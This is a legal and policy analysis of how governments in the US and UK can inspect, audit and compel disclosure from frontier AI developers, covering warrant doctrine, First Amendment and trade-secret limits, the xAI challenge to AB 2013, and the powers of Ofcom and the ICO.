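President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out using that part of the order to create a compulsory licence or approval. The White House finalised the details in August but had not released them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

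The obvious weakness of a voluntary review is that a developer can decline it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies this as a possible gap, along with a definition that covers too few models and a review too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it does not identify the legal basis. The government evidently does not always rely on voluntary cooperation, but an order to suspend access to a model does not give officials the power to inspect it.

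Two older statutes grant broader powers as written. Section 9 of the Federal Trade Commission Act gives the FTC access "at all reasonable times" to the documents of a company it is investigating. But in *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the Supreme Court refused to allow "fishing expeditions" and required some evidence that the documents were relevant. The commission normally uses written demands, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

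The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence, allows the president to inspect premises and records when necessary to administer the Act. President Biden's 2023 order used the Act to make developers report on large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could try to use the Act to inspect models, but a court would probably ask how the inspection related to defence production, and the company could still insist on a warrant.

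Other agencies may have weaker powers. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who found that many agencies could neither require companies to keep their models and code nor subpoena that material.

The most detailed proposal for change is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in committee in September. The bill would require yearly audits of large developers. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". The organisation's assessors would get "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems,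 and a developer that refused could owe up to $1 million a day.

One clause in the bill would allow something fairly close to an unannounced audit. A Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a safety incident, and could address the order to the assessor instead of the developer. The assessor would already know the company and have a standing right of access, so the developer might learn of the order only when the assessor made its first request. The assessor would still be a firm that the developer pays, and the developer could impose reasonable security rules on it. Officials could see the unredacted report and supporting materials on request, but these provisions would not let them enter the developer's premises.

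The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could come without notice if the danger left no time for it, and would expire after 45 days.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

A state adding an inspection power would also have to consider federal pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal any of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the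 Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move since then.

EPIC is right that a president acting alone cannot displace state law. Its position on agencies needs qualifying, because an agency can displace state law if Congress has authorized it. Congress does not appear to have given any agency that authority over frontier AI safety, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is on course to take effect in January.

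Congress could change this quickly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the Act's targets. The Act would very likely also override a state law on unannounced safety audits. California's privacy audits would probably survive, because the Act preserves laws that apply to businesses generally.

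### California's unannounced privacy audits

Section 7304 of title 11 of the California Code of Regulations allows the California Privacy Protection Agency to audit any "business, service provider, contractor, or person" for compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act. A frontier developer that runs a chatbot for Californians would almost certainly qualify. The agency may conduct announced or unannounced audits.

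It needs one of three grounds:

- It is investigating a possible violation of the Act.
- The company's handling of personal information presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security.
- The company has a history of breaking the Act or another privacy law.

The second ground matters most here because it requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. A company that stores millions of intimate chatbot conversations, and perhaps trains on them, plausibly poses a significant risk.

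If the company does not cooperate, the agency may issue a subpoena, seek a warrant or use its other powers. Section 7304 sets no separate fine for refusing and does not authorise forced entry. An unannounced auditor can therefore ask to come in, and a company that refuses will probably face a court hearing. The agency had to ask a court in August 2025 to enforce an investigative subpoena against the retailer Tractor Supply, which it fined $1.35 million the following month. This was an ordinary investigation, and there is no public report of the agency using section 7304 for a surprise audit of a frontier developer.

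The audit would also have to be about privacy. An auditor could examine how a developer collected personal data for training, who can read users' chats and how long the company keeps them, but not whether the model helps people make a biological weapon, which is outside the Act. The parent statute also requires the agency to protect consumers' personal information from auditors who lack a court order, warrant or subpoena. A developer could invoke that requirement to withhold its chat logs, even though these may be the records the auditor came to inspect.

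The table sets out what each measure gives a public authority.

| Measure | Documents | Testing a model | Entering premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Reports written by the developer | No | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus reports added by regulation | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory | If the developer agrees | No |
| FTC Act | Yes, for a company under investigation | No express power | Access to documents only |
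| Defense Production Act | Yes, to administer the Act | No express power | Yes, to administer the Act |
| Section 7304 | Yes, on privacy, by subpoena if necessary | No express power | With consent or a warrant |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Assessors' reports and supporting materials | By assessors, through access to systems | By assessors only |

### Why an inspector normally needs a warrant

The modern rules begin with two Supreme Court decisions from 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, San Francisco had prosecuted a tenant for refusing to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, and the Court held that he was entitled to refuse. In *See v. City of Seattle*, it applied the same rule to the owner of a locked warehouse who had turned away a fire inspector. A business can therefore insist on a warrant before inspectors enter the parts of its premises that are not open to the public.

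*Camara* also made the warrant easier to get. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime will be in a particular place. For a routine inspection, the inspector does not have to suspect the occupant of a violation. The Court instead accepted "reasonable legislative or administrative standards", such as the age of a building or the time since its last inspection.

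*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied these rules to workplace safety. Congress had allowed federal inspectors to enter workplaces without a warrant, and an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor refused to let one past the customer area. The Court sided with the contractor. It said an inspector could get a warrant with either specific evidence of a violation or a general enforcement plan based on neutral criteria. An AI regulator could use either. A safety employee's report of hidden test results would be specific evidence, and a random draw from a list of every developer above 10^26 operations would be a neutral plan.

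A random inspection plan would work even with very few companies. If a regulator randomly picked one of eight developers each quarter, including any already visited, each developer would have a 41% chance of at least one visit in a year (1 − (7/8)^4). No company could predict when it would be inspected or complain that the regulator had singled it out.

Inspectors do not need a warrant in an emergency or if the company consents, as many do. They also do not need one to use what a business offers to the public. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Court held that an undercover detective did not conduct a search by entering a bookshop and buying magazines from the shelf. By the same reasoning, an official could probably open a chatbot account and question the model as any customer might.

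### The exception for closely regulated industries

The remaining exception is the one a regulator might hope to use. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, copied identification numbers and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search. It reasoned that an owner in a closely regulated industry has a reduced expectation of privacy, and it set three conditions for inspections without a warrant:

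1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception much harder to claim. A city ordinance let police read hotel guest registers on demand, and owners who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court said it had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. Hotels needed licences and followed many rules, but the majority held that they were not closely regulated, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

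The Court also held that, outside this exception, an owner must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand for records before facing a penalty for refusing. This review is required only if the owner asks for it, and it can be quick. An officer can serve an administrative subpoena on the spot, and the owner can ask a judge to cancel it.

### Frontier AI under the *Burger* test

A regulator would have to show that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry before a court considered the three conditions. Its best argument comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless mine inspections. The Court said that a long history of regulation cannot be the only test, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. Frontier AI is new, and California's legislature has found that it could pose catastrophic risks. That finding also answers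 the public-welfare objection that defeated the hotel ordinance. A regulator could add that *Patel* did not limit the exception to industries the Court had already recognized. Justice Scalia's dissent noted that lower courts had applied it to pharmacies, nursing homes and rabbit dealers.

The developer would answer that danger alone does not make an industry closely regulated. Nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the RAISE Act has not taken effect, and both mostly require disclosure. The federal government has said in an executive order that it refuses to burden the industry with regulation. Hotels were subject to more rules than this and still kept their right to a warrant. For now, the developer has the stronger argument. The FRONTIER Act would help the regulator somewhat, because a large developer could not operate a frontier model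 without an up-to-date filing at the Commerce Department. But a filing requirement is weaker than a licensing requirement, and even licensing did not make hotels a closely regulated industry in *Patel*.

If a court did treat the industry as closely regulated, the first condition would be easy to meet, because preventing mass casualties is a substantial interest.

The second condition, necessity, is harder to meet. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a case about a gun dealer, the Court said that surprise matters more when violations are easy to hide. It contrasted guns with the building defects in *See*, which an owner cannot quickly conceal or correct. A frontier laboratory could have both kinds of violation. Staff could delete an embarrassing chat message or a log file in seconds, but they could not easily run a missing six-week safety test overnight. The regulator would stress how easily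 logs can be deleted. The developer would reply that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company, so an inspection can require a warrant and still be a surprise. This reply is strong, and the Court accepted much the same point about hotel registers in *Patel*.

No current law meets the third condition, because none sets out a programme of frontier AI inspections. Section 7304 is too open-ended to serve as a model because it does not limit the hours, places or number of audits. Congress could write a better statute by drawing on the mining law in *Dewey*, which required a fixed minimum number of inspections each year, applied to every mine, and made inspectors go to court if an operator refused entry.

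A warrantless inspection of a frontier developer would therefore probably fail today. A full licensing system could change that, but a regulator would be taking a large risk to avoid applying for a warrant, which *Camara* made fairly easy.

### Surprise with a warrant

An inspector can obtain a warrant without warning the company. In *Barlow's*, the government argued that requiring warrants would destroy the advantage of surprise, but the Court replied that an inspector could apply to a judge *ex parte* (without the other side present) and return without further notice. *Patel* confirmed that officers could still use *ex parte* warrants to carry out surprise inspections, and that an officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the hotel's guest register until the hearing. The closest equivalent for a developer might be an order to stop deleting logs and preserve a copy of them.

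An inspector who asks to enter and seeks a warrant only after being refused has already alerted the company. *Camara* suggested that inspectors should normally ask first, but allowed for exceptions when there is a good reason to seek immediate entry. A credible tip that staff were deleting test results should be such a reason.

In California, a regulator can lose the element of surprise by asking for consent to inspect. Under the state's Code of Civil Procedure, an official applying for an inspection warrant must show either that the occupant has refused consent or that there was good reason not to ask. If the occupant has refused, the official must give at least 24 hours' notice before using the warrant, unless the judge finds that the inspection has to happen immediately. An official who wants surprise should therefore apply for the warrant without asking the occupant first, and explain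 to the judge why asking would defeat the purpose.

The same code defines inspection warrants by subject: building, fire, safety, plumbing, electrical, health, labour and zoning. A catastrophic-risk inspection would arguably count as "safety". The list does not include privacy, so a company facing an audit under section 7304 could argue that the agency needs some other authority for its warrant. One sentence in a new statute could settle whether these warrants cover catastrophic-risk inspections and privacy audits.

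### What a statute would need

A legislature that wanted unannounced audits of frontier developers to survive a challenge would do best to make the warrant the normal route. None of these cases involved testing an AI model, so some of what follows is an extension of rules about warehouses and hotels. Rules on free speech and trade secrets would impose further limits on what a developer must disclose. For the Fourth Amendment, the statute would need these clauses:

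- **A warrant if the company refuses entry.** *Camara* and *See* require this for private business premises unless an exception applies.
- **Neutral criteria for choosing whom to inspect.** *Barlow's* requires either these or specific evidence of a violation. The statute could order a random draw among all developers above a computing threshold, with extra visits after a safety incident or a credible report from an employee.
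- **An application without notice.** *Barlow's* permits warrants *ex parte*. The statute should expressly allow an application before anyone asks for consent, since *Camara* treats asking first as the normal course.
- **A defined scope.** *Barlow's* relies on the warrant to tell the owner what the inspectors may look for. The statute should therefore name the records, logs and model versions that inspectors can examine, and specify whether staff must run tests for them.
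- **Review before any penalty for withholding records.** *Patel* requires this when inspectors demand records without a warrant. The hearing could take place within a day or two, with a duty to preserve the records in the meantime.
- **A narrow power to act without a warrant in an emergency.** *Camara* left room for prompt action of this kind, but the statute should limit it to cases where waiting for a judge would be dangerous.
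- **Strict limits on any routine inspection without a warrant.** *Burger* would require fixed hours, places and subjects, and *Patel* would require proof that the industry is closely regulated. *Dewey* favours a set frequency and a court order, instead of force, when a company refuses. The legislature should make this clause severable, so that the rest of the statute survives if a court strikes it down.

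## Free speech and trade secret limits on compelled disclosure in the United States

A warrant lets officials enter a developer's offices, but it does not settle what the government can make the developer disclose. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to force people and companies to speak. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, which can include trade secrets. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which argues the industry side of these cases, says mandatory disclosure often intrudes on privacy and can violate the Fifth Amendment. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has challenged a California law on training data under both amendments.

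### Three tests for compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish something dictates words that the company might not have chosen, so courts treat it as a regulation of speech. Whether it survives depends largely on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
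- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

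In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about a service. Courts have since applied the decision to cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat.

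In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld a required notice to phone buyers about radiation. The court rejected the view of some judges and companies that *Zauderer* should apply only to misleading advertising.

The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" is a bigger obstacle for AI laws. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because the notices concerned abortion. The Ninth Circuit has since refused to apply it to cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about most catastrophic risks from AI, so a law that made developers label a model as a possible aid to bioterrorism would probably not get *Zauderer* review.

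### Facts and opinions

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show how much depends on whether a company must state facts or opinions.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social network X challenged California's AB 587. The law required large platforms to publish their terms of service and to report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Attorney General would then publish the reports. The trial court applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech and that the reporting requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. The court reasoned that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but the reports would force it to reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

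*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI safety. A technology trade association challenged the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required businesses to assess the risks to children before launching an online service that children were likely to use. The assessment had to cover risks such as exposure to harmful content and include a plan to reduce them. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked this requirement because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and act on them. The court blocked it even though the statute kept the assessments confidential and gave them only to the Attorney General, on request. Legal Newsline reports that the trial judge blocked the entire Act again in March 2025, and that the Ninth Circuit issued an opinion on the state's second appeal in March 2026.

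A frontier developer could argue that requiring it to assess catastrophic risk compels it to express an opinion, just as requiring a company to assess which content harms children does. The state could reasonably respond that a developer assessing whether its model can hack a bank is judging its own product, whereas deciding which content harms children means judging other people's speech, which raises a censorship concern.

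### The Oregon drug-price ruling

A later ruling helped regulators who ask for reports instead of publication. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), drug manufacturers challenged an Oregon law requiring them to report their prices, and the reasons for them, to a state agency. The agency publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The trial court ruled for the manufacturers, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025.

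Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* explains that, under this ruling, a duty to report to the government gets strict scrutiny only if it compels a political or ideological statement. The assessments in *NetChoice* arguably required such statements, since people's views on what harms children are often political. A report on how often a model succeeded in a hacking test seems closer to a report on drug prices.

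*Stolfi* may be overturned. The manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to review it, and the Court has asked for the federal government's opinion, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. xAI filed a brief supporting the manufacturers in March 2026.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists what the summary must cover, including:

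- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges are sometimes enough, and their types
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
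- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law covers systems released as far back as 2022. It exempts those used solely for security, for operating aircraft or for federal national defence. It does not require developers to publish model weights or source code, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) points out.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a brief summary of its own the next day. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to suspend the law during the case. The company argued that AB 2013 dictates content and favours a viewpoint, so strict scrutiny applies. It also argued that the law would fail any test, because consumers care about how well a model works and only competitors would use details of its training data. The viewpoint argument relied on a legislative analysis suggesting that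 disclosure would help to "identify and mitigate biases". California replied that the summaries are commercial speech and help people choose between AI products.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue, since California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He treated AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public, which gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that the speech probably was commercial, because the summaries help people compare models. The language about bias came from a supporter of the bill, and the statute did not require developers to discuss bias.

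Judge Bernal then declined to use *Zauderer*, because the case was too far from misleading advertising, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found it hard to believe xAI's claim that no consumer could use the information, but the evidence did not yet show whether the law demanded more than it needed to. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, which is less than the likelihood of success that an injunction requires. He also rejected a claim that the law was too vague, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

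The order only refused to suspend AB 2013 during the case, and no court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked the court on 18 November to reverse the decision and that the court had not ruled by 28 November.

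California may do better on appeal than it did before Judge Bernal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting the state, argues that *CTIA* already extended *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising. That seems right, and it makes the judge's reason for not applying *Zauderer* look weak. The group compares the summaries to ingredient labels and adds that developers, unlike shops that must display a government warning, write the summaries in their own words and can include any context they like.

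xAI's best answer is that *Stolfi* involved reports to an agency, while AB 2013 requires publication. If the Ninth Circuit agreed and also took a narrow view of commercial speech, it could apply strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that such a ruling could endanger the public disclosures in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies more grounds for suing. An opponent of the lawsuit told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

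### When disclosure takes a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. Publishing the information therefore destroys the trade secret, even if the owner can still use the information.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. Federal law let the agency publish some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products. The Court decided the case mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data.

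From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. The EPA would take Monsanto's property if it disclosed or used those data in breach of the guarantee. The Court found no taking for data submitted before that period, when there was no guarantee, or after it, when Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to submit data in return for registration. It also refused to block the law, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation.

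*Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which the full First Circuit decided in 2002, limits the argument that *Monsanto* lets a state pass a disclosure law and tell companies to accept it or leave the market. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each cigarette brand in order of quantity, and officials could publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. The court blocked the law as a taking, although the judges in the majority did not agree on their reasons. The lead opinion stressed that publication would destroy recipes the companies had long kept secret, and that permission to sell a legal product was not a government benefit that Massachusetts could offer in exchange for them. The Supreme Court later took a similar view of selling raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015).

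xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, so it chose their training data without notice of the law. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards, knowing the rule. Under *Monsanto* alone, its claim is therefore stronger for the two older models, while *Philip Morris* would help it with all four.

xAI also makes a more ambitious argument. Its motion relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found a taking because California had let union organisers onto private farms. By analogy, xAI argues that any law ending its right to keep others away from a trade secret is automatically a taking, whatever it expected. This is hard to reconcile with *Monsanto*, where the Court recognised the same right to exclude others and still found no taking of the data submitted after 1978.

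Judge Bernal did not have to choose between these theories, because xAI had not shown that it had a particular secret to lose. xAI described why datasets matter in the industry but did not allege that it used unique sources or unusual cleaning methods. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could fix this by describing its secrets to the court under seal. It would still have to explain why a high-level summary would reveal them, since the Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published such summaries.

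*Stolfi* weakened trade secret claims too. The Ninth Circuit rejected the drug manufacturers' takings claim, though inversecondemnation, a law blog, notes that Oregon had not published any trade secrets. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), the question for the Supreme Court is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep trade secrets. Frontier AI is not highly regulated, so a state could not rely much on this part of the ruling. The same lack of regulation also helps a developer insist on a warrant.

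### Confidential disclosure to a regulator

Giving information to a regulator in confidence avoids most of the property problem, because the secret keeps its value as long as competitors do not learn it. In *Monsanto*, the possible taking came from publishing the data or using them to help rivals, not from merely holding them. In *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court said that a search consistent with the Fourth Amendment and state law does not take property, which also helps inspectors.

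The law has to back any promise of confidentiality. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, and freedom of information law exempts trade secrets from release. A state would need similar rules. Once it has them, it cannot easily abandon them, because in *Monsanto* a guarantee of secrecy made later disclosure a possible taking.

Confidentiality does less to answer a free speech objection than a trade secret one. In *NetChoice*, the duty to write assessments failed even though the assessments were confidential. It matters more whether the company must write something new. An inspector who copies an existing test log does not make the developer say anything, and courts would normally judge the demand under the rules on searches. But a regulator who orders the developer to write an assessment of whether its model threatens humanity is compelling speech,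 even if only one official reads it.

Courts may also be less willing to trust a regulator to keep disclosures confidential if it has leaked information before. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the Attorney General the names of major donors in confidence. The state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the charities' confidential forms online. The case was about freedom of association, which a developer's test logs rarely involve, but a developer would certainly cite the leak.

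An unannounced audit is easier to defend constitutionally than a transparency law in one respect, because inspectors mostly want existing records and do not need to publish them.

### Four demands compared

The ratings in the table are predictions of how strong a developer's combined speech and property objections would be, because no court has ruled on most of these demands.

| Demand | Publication | Confidential disclosure to a regulator |
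|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Weak, if the policy already exists | Very weak |
| Evaluation results | Moderate, or strong if the developer must judge the danger | Weak for existing results |
| Training-data summary | Moderate, rising with the detail | Weak |
| Model weights | Very strong | Moderate, mainly about security |

A safety policy is the easiest disclosure to compel. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require platforms to publish policies they already had. SB 53 goes somewhat further by prescribing what a developer's safety framework must cover, so a company could argue that the law makes it adopt the state's view of catastrophic risk. But several developers published such frameworks before any law required it, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets.

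The wording of a demand for evaluation results matters a great deal, because it can require a developer to state a fact about its product, such as "The model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks," or an opinion, such as "The model poses an unacceptable risk." *NetChoice* would be the developer's best precedent against having to state the opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid forcing companies to adopt the government's framing of contested issues. A regulator could collect the scores and write its own conclusion. Publishing the detailed test records is riskier than publishing the scores, because the records may reveal the developer's methods or help an attacker.

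The risk that a training-data summary poses to trade secrets depends on how detailed it is. A competitor would learn little from a statement that a model was trained on public web pages and licensed news, but a list of every source with its share of the total would be much like the cigarette recipes in *Philip Morris*. AB 2013 seems closer to the low-risk end because it requires a high-level summary, though it does not define "high-level".

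Forcing a developer to publish its model weights would be the most extreme form of disclosure. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run the model, so publication would destroy most of the value of the developer's investment. Even if a state could justify such an order on safety grounds, it might owe billions of dollars in compensation. Confidential access raises a more practical objection, because someone could steal the weights from the regulator. Inspectors could largely avoid this by testing the model on the developer's own machines and taking away only the results.

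## Legal powers in the United Kingdom, South Korea and China

Of these three countries, only South Korea has a law that lets officials enter a company, sometimes without notice, to check the safety of its most powerful AI models. British regulators can search premises without notice, but only to enforce online safety or data protection law. Chinese inspectors can make a company explain its training data and algorithms, though the rules they enforce mainly concern the content chatbots generate for the public.

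### Ofcom and online safety in the UK

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The Act covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom has said an AI tool that searches several websites can count as a search service, so ChatGPT probably qualifies at least in part.

Other chatbots may fall outside the Act. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, but said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them. A minister told MPs in May that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to Westminster Brief.

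Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can send a company an information notice that requires it to demonstrate its algorithm by running a test while an official watches remotely in real time. According to Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), the company gets at least seven days' notice and usually sees a draft of the information notice first. The company's own staff then run the test while an official watches over a video call. Ofcom can do this even if the company has no premises in the UK.

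A week's notice gives a company enough time to rehearse a demonstration, and Ofcom cannot operate the system itself. Ofcom can supply its own test data but would probably send it in advance. The guidance mentions protecting the files with a password. If Ofcom withheld the password until the test began, the company could not prepare for particular questions, so an announced test would still have some element of surprise.

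Ofcom may also send an information notice to anyone who appears to have the information it needs, including companies that the Act does not otherwise regulate. A developer that only supplies a model to a social network might therefore have to hand over documents about the model. Remote viewing applies only to regulated services and certain businesses that support them.

Under section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert, to report on whether a provider is breaking its duties or might do so. Ofcom can also make the provider appoint the expert. The provider must help the expert, who could examine an algorithm in much more depth than an official could on a video call.

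### Ofcom's powers of entry

Schedule 12 of the Act sets out three ways for Ofcom to enter premises. For an audit, it must give 28 days' notice. It can then have the company demonstrate its algorithms on site and make willing staff available for interview. An inspection without a warrant requires seven days' notice.

The third way is a warrant from a magistrate, and Ofcom says it will not typically warn a company before using one. There must be reasonable grounds to suspect that the provider has broken an enforceable duty and that relevant evidence is on the premises. One of several further conditions must also be met, such as that the company has refused entry before, that Ofcom needs access urgently, or that giving notice would "defeat the object of entry". Ofcom's example of the last condition is a risk that someone will destroy evidence.

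Officials with a warrant can use reasonable force, seize equipment and bring technical experts. They can also demand electronic information that "may be accessed from the premises". This wording seems to cover a file on a Californian server that staff in London can open, whereas the EU's rules are unclear on this point. Unlike an American inspector, Ofcom cannot get a warrant for a random check, because the magistrate needs grounds for suspicion.

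A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Intentionally obstructing an inspector is a crime.

So far, Ofcom has mostly asked for documents. Its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that Ofcom requested and received 104 risk assessment records that year and found notable problems in how companies had done the assessments. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer information notices. It does not appear to have announced any remote viewing, skilled person's report, audit or entry under the Act.

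### The Information Commission

The UK's data protection regulator can demand entry at very short notice without going to a judge. The Information Commission took over this power from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September 2026. Under section 146 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the regulator can serve an "assessment notice" on an organisation that handles personal data. The notice can require the organisation to let officials in, show and explain documents and equipment, and let them observe how it processes personal data.

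The amount of warning depends on the regulator's reasons. Normally the company does not have to comply until the time for an appeal, usually 28 days, has run out, and an appeal suspends the notice. If the matter is urgent, the regulator can shorten this to seven days. If the regulator reasonably suspects an offence or a breach of the main data protection duties, and explains why seven days would be too long, the Act sets no minimum notice period. An official could apparently deliver the notice in person and ask to come in immediately. The company could still refuse, and the official would then need a warrant to force entry.

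The ICO learned in 2018 that announcing a search gives people time to delete files. During its investigation of Cambridge Analytica over the misuse of Facebook users' data, the Commissioner had to seek a warrant under the previous law to search the company's London office, and announced this on television four days before the search. Parliament gave the regulator stronger powers later that spring.

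Later in 2018 the ICO used its ordinary power to serve assessment notices on the credit agencies Experian, Equifax and Callcredit. There seems to be no public example of a short-notice assessment at a frontier AI developer. The ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual* describes compulsory audits as a tool for high-risk processing or continual failure to follow the rules. Training models on personal data from across the internet could plausibly count as high-risk processing.

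Since February 2026, the regulator has also been able to use an assessment notice to make a company commission and pay for a report by an expert the regulator has approved. The report could examine how a model memorises personal data, which officials could hardly determine by watching a screen. The regulator can now also compel people to attend interviews, whereas an assessment notice only covers interviews with staff who agree to talk. The ICO's *Data Protection Enforcement Procedural Guidance* (2025), a consultation draft, includes a procedure for urgent interviews.

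All these powers are for enforcing data protection law, so, like California's privacy audits, they do not cover a model's dangerous abilities.

### What the AI Security Institute can compel

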